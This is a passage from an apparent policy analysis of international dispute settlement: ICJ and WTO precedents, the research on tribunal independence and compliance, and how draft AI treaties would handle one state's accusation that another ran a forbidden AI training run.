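Powerful states can also avoid a ruling by never accepting jurisdiction. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States and China, did not consent to the court hearing the claims against them. In 2016 the court dismissed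 the remaining three cases without considering whether those states had broken their duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the three states could not have been aware that it opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

A state that wants a ruling therefore needs to accuse the other state clearly and directly before going to court. Britain responded to the case in 2017 by tightening its declaration, which now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear powers in the non-proliferation treaty also consent and take part.

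### Trade panels and measured retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) combines binding rulings with a legal limit on retaliation. If two members cannot settle a trade dispute, a panel, usually of three experts, decides whether one has broken the rules. Under GATT, the earlier trade treaty, the losing country could stop members from adopting the ruling. The WTO's founders reversed this in 1995, so that members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it.

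If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Arbitrators set the amount, which must match the harm to the winner's trade. In 2019, for example, they found that China could retaliate against up to $3.6 billion of American trade a year in a dispute over import duties. In 2022, they set the limit at $645 million a year in another such dispute. The limit stops a government from using a small violation to justify much larger retaliation.

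The remedy usually applies only to future harm. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. After losing at the WTO and facing European retaliation, it removed them in December 2003. It owed no compensation for the 21 months in between, so a government can gain from a temporary violation even if it obeys the final ruling.

A losing country could originally appeal to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms. American governments of both parties complained that the body was creating obligations that countries had never accepted and treating its past decisions as precedents. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, which required consensus. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases, and its last member left in 2020.

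The WTO's founders removed the losing party's veto over rulings but let any member veto the appointment of appeal judges. The appeals body now has no judges, so a losing party can leave a ruling unresolved by appealing it. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel found its tariffs on Chinese goods illegal. China, the European Union and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

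### What the United States and China accept today

Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States has left several agreements that let other states sue it. In 2005, after losing cases about foreign prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulates, it left the protocol that had given the court jurisdiction over those cases. In 2018 it announced that it was leaving a similar protocol on diplomatic relations and ended a treaty that Iran had used to sue it.

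American courts also need not carry out the international court's judgments. Harrison argues in *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence* that decisions of international tribunals do not by themselves have effect in domestic law. The US Supreme Court took a similar position on the international court's judgments in 2008, and Texas then executed a Mexican prisoner whose conviction the international court had ordered the United States to review.

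The People's Republic of China has never accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction and usually opts out of treaty clauses that refer disputes to it. It has taken part in advisory proceedings, which produce non-binding opinions. Like the United States, it has accepted binding decisions more readily on trade and investment.

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, compulsory jurisdiction | Gave notice of withdrawal in 1985 | Never accepted by the People's Republic |
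| Law of the sea arbitration | Not a party to the convention | Bound, except for boundaries, military activities and some other matters |
| WTO panels | Bound, but can appeal into the void | Bound, and accepts arbitration of appeals with some members |
| International Organization for Mediation | Not a member | Founding member, but the process is voluntary |

The United States and China designed their own dispute procedure for their trade agreement of January 2020, with no role for outsiders. A complaint went from officials to deputy ministers and then to senior trade negotiators. If they failed to agree, the complaining government could take a proportionate measure. The other government could not retaliate if it thought the measure was in good faith. If it thought otherwise, its remedy was to leave the agreement on sixty days' notice. China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports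 it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, and consultations did not close the gap.

Both governments have kept binding decisions out of major security questions, though neither rejects such decisions on principle. The agreement between them left each side to judge the other's compliance.

### Which treaties provide for disputes

*If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos, 2007) found provisions for settling disputes in about half of a random sample of agreements registered with the UN. The agreements covered economics, the environment, human rights and security. The version of the sample in *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos, 2012) contains 234 agreements, 47 of them on security.

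The figure covers everything from a promise to hold friendly talks to compulsory adjudication, so the share of agreements that send disputes to a court is well below half. According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, fewer than a third of environmental agreements have a dispute clause, and the share is about twice as high for human rights agreements.

Koremenos wanted to know which half includes them. One team of researchers recorded the provisions in each agreement, and another judged what problem the states had been trying to solve. Dispute clauses were more common where states faced one or more of these difficulties:

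- They were uncertain about something important, such as the other side's behaviour or future conditions.
- Each could gain by cheating while the others complied, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
- A government might later want to break a promise that it sincerely meant when it signed.

Koremenos concludes that states add dispute procedures when they are likely to need them and otherwise leave them out to save effort. If so, agreements without such a clause are not necessarily defective. But the finding describes what states choose, not whether the clauses work. The researchers also had to infer the problem underlying each agreement from historical evidence, which is more error-prone than counting clauses.

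In a working paper with the same title as the book, Koremenos (2009) also finds that states are more willing to delegate authority when an agreement has many or varied members, and that the presence of a superpower makes no clear difference. Dispute settlement is the task states delegate most often. They are less likely to delegate it when an agreement is precise, perhaps because exact wording leaves less to interpret, or because governments that distrust judges insist on exact wording.

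Only 17 percent of security agreements contain punishment provisions, compared with 46 percent of economic agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, although states have strong reasons to cheat on it. Koremenos argues that negotiators sometimes deliberately leave such provisions out because everyone understands that powerful states will respond to violations anyway. This gives powerful states more flexibility, but smaller states cannot know in advance what response to expect or whether it will be fair.

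In *The Cost of Credibility*, Andrew Guzman argues that one reason governments avoid compulsory dispute settlement, even when it would improve compliance, is that it imposes a joint loss on the parties whenever a violation happens anyway. For example, a judgment may damage the violator's reputation without giving the victim an equal benefit.

Suppose a violation does the two parties 50 units of harm in total, and a compulsory clause would cut its yearly chance from 30 to 20 percent. The clause prevents 5 units of harm a year on average. If each remaining violation causes the parties an extra loss of *L* units under the clause, the expected extra loss is 0.2*L* a year, so the clause is worthwhile only if *L* is below 25. If *L* is higher, negotiators might reject the clause even though it would prevent a third of violations.

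### Whether independent courts work better

Law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argue that governments should keep tight control over international judges. They call a tribunal *dependent* if the parties appoint its members for a particular dispute, and *independent* if its judges have fixed terms and can hear cases without the parties' fresh consent. Dependent judges have to satisfy both sides if they want to be appointed again, so they will look for an outcome that both prefer to a continuing dispute. Independent judges may instead follow their own ideals or favour states outside the dispute, and governments will then ignore their rulings.

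Posner and Yoo argue that domestic judges can be independent because police enforce their judgments and legislatures can correct their mistakes, but that international courts have no police or legislature to do this. They cite the International Court of Justice, whose judgments states obeyed more often when they had consented more directly to its jurisdiction.

| How the case reached the court, 1947–2003 | Obeyed | Not obeyed | Compliance rate | Not classified |
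|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 86% | 1 |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 60% | 32 |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 40% | 20 |

The last rate is based on only ten cases, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between special agreements and compulsory jurisdiction only about 3 percent of the time. A more serious problem, which Posner and Yoo acknowledge, is that states probably agree to go to court when they already want a settlement. A country that a rival takes to court over a war is less likely to obey the ruling, however the court selects its judges.

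Posner and Yoo also scored each tribunal's independence from 0 to 5, with one point each for features such as permanent judges and compulsory jurisdiction. The table lists these scores alongside their compliance figures. For the two trade bodies, the compliance figures show how often a complaint led to full concessions, including in settlements.

| Tribunal | Independence | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
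| Temporary arbitral tribunals | 0 | 44–94% |
| GATT trade panels | 0 | 38% |
| International Court of Justice, treaty or special agreement | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| International Court of Justice, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
| WTO | 5 | 66% |

Taken together, the figures show almost no relationship between independence and compliance. Posner and Yoo get a negative relationship by excluding the two European courts, which they say belong to a political community unlike the rest of the world, and by setting aside the WTO, which they do not think improved on GATT.

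Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, object to those exclusions. At the time, the European human rights court covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan, which hardly formed a close political community. Governments fully complied with 73 percent of adverse rulings in the WTO's first years, compared with 54 percent under GATT from 1980 to 1994 and 42 percent over GATT's whole history. Posner and Yoo had already argued that the gap between 73 and 54 percent is not statistically significant. Helfer and Slaughter suspect them of choosing the periods that suit their thesis.

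Compliance is harder to count than either set of percentages suggests. Helfer and Slaughter cite a study by Colter Paulson of fourteen cases brought before the International Court of Justice since 1987. Paulson found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five, and found no sign that special agreements helped. The count also depends on when it is made. Albania refused to pay Britain after losing the court's first contentious case in 1949, but reached a settlement in 1992.

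High compliance with a court's rulings, like high compliance with treaties, may only mean that little was required of states. A court enforcing a demanding treaty may change behaviour a great deal and still meet frequent resistance. A good court may even have a lower compliance rate, because governments settle the easy cases once they know they would lose, and only the hardest reach judgment. Both sides accept this last problem, which makes compliance rates a poor test of either theory.

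Helfer and Slaughter theorize that states create independent courts to make their promises believable, because a government cannot reassure anyone by agreeing to obey judges it controls. They expect independent courts to be most useful for demanding treaties, for shared resources, and for agreements that give rights to private parties. If two countries quarrel over migratory fish, for instance, judges who need to please both might let each catch more, at the expense of every other country that depends on the stock.

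States still limit what independent judges can do, through precise drafting, appointments and the threat of political resistance. Helfer and Slaughter call this *constrained independence*. They also concede that dependent tribunals may work as well as independent ones in disputes between two states, where each can already threaten to respond in kind. Most of Posner and Yoo's successful examples, including the Iran-United States tribunal, handled disputes of this kind. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they seem, since Posner and Yoo's fits bilateral bargains and Helfer and Slaughter's fits treaties in which a settlement between two members could harm the rest.

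A victim's power to retaliate may matter more than the tribunal's design. Posner and Yoo cite research by the economist Chad Bown, who studied trade disputes from 1973 to 1998 and found no evidence that the WTO's procedures opened markets more effectively than GATT's. Complaints were more successful when the complaining country bought a large share of the other's exports and so could hurt it by raising tariffs. A ruling can set how much retaliation is lawful, but it does little to help a weak country retaliate.

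States that want independent judges must also decide how to hold them accountable. Dunoff and Pollack argue in *Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that a court can have at most two of three qualities in full: independence, accountability to governments, and transparency about how each judge voted. Judges who publish their votes and need governments to reappoint them have a reason to avoid offending those governments. Keeping votes secret protects judges only partly. WTO appeal rulings did not normally identify individual views, yet in 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, because it objected to decisions he had joined.

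## How each way of settling disputes would handle an AI case

The main AI treaty texts would give State A little chance of a ruling on State B's undeclared building. Two of them only require the parties to look for a peaceful settlement. A third proposes an adjudicator whose findings would go to a council of governments. The MIRI draft has a detailed procedure with short deadlines, but B can stop the inquiry with a single vote if it is the United States or China. A court, an arbitral panel or a body of experts would each handle parts of the dispute better, provided B had accepted its authority in advance.

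### What the AI texts provide

Under Article XII of the Miotti text, the parties to a dispute must consult each other to try to settle it by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. The article refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which already obliges them to do much the same. B could therefore comply by meeting A's diplomats and denying everything. The text also requires each party to develop and test an emergency plan for halting dangerous AI development, so B should at least be able to stop its company, but B itself would decide whether the company was doing anything that needed to be stopped.

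Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention is similar, except that the parties can also ask a Conference of the Parties to help them reach a "friendly settlement". The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention even when no party has been accused of a breach. It must meet if a majority of parties request it, but a single aggrieved state cannot force a meeting. Most supervision is domestic. Each party must have independent oversight bodies and let people complain to national authorities if AI violates their rights. That suits a human rights treaty, because the victims of a breach usually live in the country that committed it, but it doesn't suit A's complaint about a training run in B.

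Cass-Beggs and colleagues would divide the work among several institutions. An agency would monitor compliance, a scientific commission would assess how dangerous AI systems are, and an adjudicator would hear disputes between states. The adjudicator would recommend remedies or penalties to a council, which would decide on enforcement. It could also hear cases from countries that lack adequate laws of their own, such as rules on who pays for harm. Their outline doesn't specify who would appoint the adjudicator, whether B could refuse to appear or how the council would vote.

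These provisions are thin partly because of doubt that governments would accept anything stronger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) thought an international AI organisation with binding powers to settle disputes would suit the problem better than a looser one. But they proposed starting with non-binding standards, because they saw no prospect of governments agreeing to such powers before knowing what they wanted to regulate. Much of the later work has concentrated on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, leaves enforcement outside its scope.

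### State A's complaint under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set out the fullest procedure, in Articles X and XI of their draft. They borrowed much of it from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened the time for answering a complaint from ten days to five.

| Step | Deadline | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A notifies B, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body | None | Nobody |
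| B acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | B, by breaking the treaty |
| B gives an explanation | 5 days | B, by breaking the treaty |
| The council approves a challenge inspection | None | Any council member |
| B opens the building | 24 hours after the council's call | B, by breaking the treaty |
| A and B approve the inspectors | None | A or B |
| The council finds a violation and chooses a response | None | Any council member |

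The procedure could work quickly against a smaller country. If A complained on a Monday morning, B's explanation would be due by Saturday morning. If the council approved an inspection at once, inspectors could enter the building on Sunday. In those six days, a thousand H100s at half speed could do about a quarter of the computation the cap allows for one run.

If A first asked for an explanation, B would have most of a week to wipe its records before the council called for an inspection. A could avoid giving this warning, because Article X lets a party request an inspection without asking for an explanation. Once the council had called for an inspection, officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the inspectors found a violation, the council could require extra monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

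Now suppose that A is the United States and B is China, or the reverse. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the two-member council, and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so B can stop the inquiry by voting against the inspection. B's duty to open the building begins only when the council calls for an inspection, so B has not refused to let inspectors in. Even if B allowed the inspection and the inspectors found proof of a forbidden run, B could presumably still block the council's finding, since the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions.

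Scher and colleagues modelled the MIRI draft's inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the convention's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Article IX of the convention also lets a party take a complaint past the council by requesting a special session of all the parties, if its doubts are not resolved within 60 days or it considers the matter urgent. The MIRI draft has no similar step, so a smaller country that accused the United States could not take its complaint further after an American veto.

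Instead, Scher and colleagues rely on the separate verification programmes that the United States and China would run. The technical body would share everything it learned with both, so A would know a great deal about B's declared data centres. But the technical body might know nothing about an undeclared one, and A would then depend on its own satellites and spies.

Sharing everything could also expose A's informant. Under Article X, the technical body may reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but it must also pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The draft does not specify which rule takes priority. If B is one of those two countries, the technical body might have to give B an engineer's report about the building, including the engineer's identity.

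Independent verification would help A decide what to believe. A could then take Protective Actions without waiting for a ruling, because the council reviews them only afterwards. A could presumably block a finding that it had attacked B without good reason, just as B could block the inspection.

Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before using force. Governments do not always wait that long. An American-led coalition bombed sites in Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

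### A court, an arbitral panel and an expert body

The next table assumes that A and B had both agreed in advance to accept the authority of an outside body.

| | International Court of Justice | Arbitral panel | Expert fact-finding body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Usually years | Days to years, depending on preparation | Days or weeks if inspectors are ready |
| Secret evidence | B sees what A files | Arbitrators could see it alone if the treaty allowed | Experts can use it as a lead and check it on site |
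| Technical knowledge | Judges are lawyers but can appoint experts | The parties can choose engineers | High |
| Interim orders | Binding, often within weeks | If the treaty allows | Could preserve evidence, but would need extra powers to halt training |
| Remedy | Can order B to stop and make amends | Whatever the treaty lets the panel order | A report |

The International Court of Justice would take too long to reach a final judgment, but it might issue an interim order in time to matter. Ukraine brought a case after Russia invaded in February 2022, and the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations 18 days after Ukraine filed. Russia ignored the order. In 18 days, the chips in B's building could do about three quarters of a run at the cap.

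Secrecy would be a bigger problem for A. In the court's first contentious case, over mines that damaged British warships off Albania in 1946, Britain refused to produce some naval orders because they were secret, and the judges did not hold this against it. But Britain could win without those papers, while A may need its secret evidence to prove that the forbidden run happened.

The judges in that case also accepted circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the coast where the explosions took place. But the evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A could offer satellite readings of the building's power use and tests of the company's model. B would repeat its innocent explanations for both, which might create reasonable doubt.

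An arbitral panel could be much faster, but only if states prepared for it. The arbitration between the Philippines and China took three and a half years. At the Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport usually decides urgent disputes within a day, because its arbitrators are already there and everyone has accepted the rules. States could keep a panel of arbitrators on call, including engineers with security clearance. The main difficulty would be persuading B to accept a decision based on evidence it was not allowed to see.

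A could use its intelligence to tell the experts where to look, and they would base their report on what they found there rather than on the intelligence itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency did something similar when intelligence from member states led it to demand a special inspection of North Korea.

The experts could also test B's claim that the chips were answering customers' queries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they run the same model with the same inputs and random settings and remove a few other sources of variation. The experts could rerun a random sample of logged queries on a computer that both sides trusted, then check whether such queries accounted for all the chips' work.

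This test depends on B having kept its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing usage data would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. It also suggests that, to protect privacy, companies might need to keep the data for only a few days, but A suspects four months of activity. The people running an undeclared building may have kept no records. The experts would then have to question staff and suppliers. Construction workers, electricity providers and finance departments may know something about a hidden data centre, even if they know little about AI.

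If the first inspection was inconclusive, the experts could ask B for clarification and then investigate the company more closely, which would be too expensive to do for every company in B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the expense and trouble would also encourage states to keep good records. But a fact-finding body could not make B act on its report.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of meaning

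A and B disagree about what happened in the building and about what the treaty forbids. B has already admitted that its company trained an old model in several rounds. If those rounds count as one run, the experts only need to add up the computation in the company's records. If they don't, A has to prove that the company carried out a single large run, which requires far more access and perhaps A's secret evidence. Settling the meaning of the rule first would therefore make sense.

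| Question | Kind of dispute | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Were the chips training a model or running one? | Fact | Technical experts |
| How much computation did each round use? | Fact | Technical experts |
| Does fine-tuning count as training? | Meaning | A standing legal panel |
| Do several rounds count as one run? | Meaning | A standing legal panel |
| Did A's inspectors get the access B had promised them? | Mostly fact | Arbitrators chosen by A and B |
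| Should other parties impose sanctions? | Policy | A council of governments |

The MIRI draft settles one of these questions by including fine-tuning in its definition of a training run. The definition also covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and one of its examples is iterative self-play, in which a model improves over many rounds. A could argue that the company's rounds likewise formed a single process. B could reply that the draft sets a separate ceiling for each run after a model's main training, which would be odd if all the runs counted together.

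A's argument would be stronger under the Miotti text, where the limit applies to AI systems instead of training runs. That limit is based on the computation "required to develop" a system, which suggests counting every round. But B might say that a more efficient developer would have required less computation.

A legal panel with fixed membership would suit these questions better than arbitrators whom A and B appointed for the case. A and B might both welcome a ruling that let each of them train a model in unlimited small rounds, but that ruling would make the cap worthless to everyone else. Independent judges have less reason to favour it.

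Before anyone started training, parties could also ask the panel what a rule meant. Nobody would have to make an accusation or reveal a secret, and B's company would know what the rule allowed. The United States might object that the panel was inventing obligations, as it accused the World Trade Organization's appeal judges of doing. Negotiators could reduce that risk by letting the parties amend the definition to overturn an interpretation.

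The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan divides disputes in roughly this way. A neutral expert, an engineer, decides certain technical questions, and a court of arbitration hears other disputes. In 2007 the expert's ruling settled a dispute over one Indian dam. But in 2016 India asked for a neutral expert and Pakistan asked for a court over the same two hydroelectric projects. The World Bank appointed both in 2022, and India refused to take part in the court's proceedings. An AI treaty that divided disputes between two bodies would need to name one person or panel to decide which body hears each case.

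Some questions would be hard to assign even then. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, and the training process rewards the good ones. Chips do much the same work when producing those answers as when serving customers. B's claim that its chips were only running existing models could be literally true even if the company used the answers to train the new one. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but does not make clear whether the computation used to produce the answers counts towards the limit. Experts could measure that computation, but the legal panel would have to decide whether to include it.

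AI systems might help interpret the treaty, though the proposals are at an early stage. *Treaty-Following AI* considers agents that apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation to their own conduct. Judging a dispute between two governments is a different task, and one government would be unlikely to accept the verdict of a model that the other had trained.

### Getting past the accused state's veto

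The obvious fix is to bar B from voting on its own case, but in a council of two that would leave A as both accuser and judge. The council would need more members, and A should probably abstain too. The 15-member council in MIRI's companion draft would then have 13 voters, though many of them might be allies of one side or the other. An abstention rule would also work only if powerful governments followed it. The UN Charter already requires Security Council members to abstain from some votes on disputes they are party to, but the council has rarely applied the rule in recent decades.

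A smaller change would be to let an inspection go ahead unless every member of the council voted to stop it. A would not vote against its own request, so B could no longer block the inspection. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked the same way. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each party's territory, which would prevent A from harassing B with endless inspections. B would have the same right to inspect A, which might make the arrangement acceptable to both.

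Using the same rule for penalties would be more dangerous, because A could punish B merely by complaining. A temporary shutdown of the suspected chips might be a reasonable compromise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $2 an hour for each H100 in one of its estimates. At that price, switching off a thousand of them for thirty days would cost about $1.4 million, which A could promise to repay if the inspectors found nothing. Shutting down a data centre with 100,000 H100s for the same period would cost about $144 million, and B would have a much stronger reason to object. Neither shutdown would stop anyone from using a model that the company had already copied elsewhere.

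The treaty could also require B to explain its conduct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. How much evidence a refusal provides depends on how often innocent states would refuse. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and that a guilty state would refuse inspections nine times in ten, while an innocent one, worried about its companies' secrets, would refuse three times in ten. A refusal would then raise the chance that B was guilty from 50 to 75 percent. If better protection for secrets cut refusals by innocent states to one in twenty, a refusal would raise the chance to 95 percent. A government that wants refusals to be strong evidence against its rival therefore has a reason to protect that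 rival's secrets.

Agreeing on experts before a dispute would remove another way to cause delay. In the MIRI draft, the inspected and requesting parties must both approve the inspection team, although the technical body keeps lists of acceptable inspectors. Each state could instead reject names from these lists once a year, and the technical body could then choose a team by lot from the rest. There may be few names to choose from. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers and that Europe has at least 200. Some of them presumably work with the governments or companies they would have to inspect.

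Automatic triggers would go further by removing the need for an accuser. According to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, neither the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection organisation nor its director-general can request an investigation of a suspicious site on their own authority. An AI treaty could instead require an inspection whenever an undeclared building used more than a set amount of power and had cooling equipment typical of a data centre. A would not need to reveal an informant, and B could accept the visit without treating it as an insult.

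Such a trigger would produce many false alarms if hidden data centres were rare. Suppose B has 1,000 buildings that use a lot of power, and two of them hide forbidden chips. A trigger that detects 90 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other buildings would lead to about 22 inspections, slightly more than the MIRI draft allows in a year. Only about one in twelve would find forbidden chips. That rate might be tolerable for sending inspectors, but it would be far too low to justify sanctions or a strike on the building.
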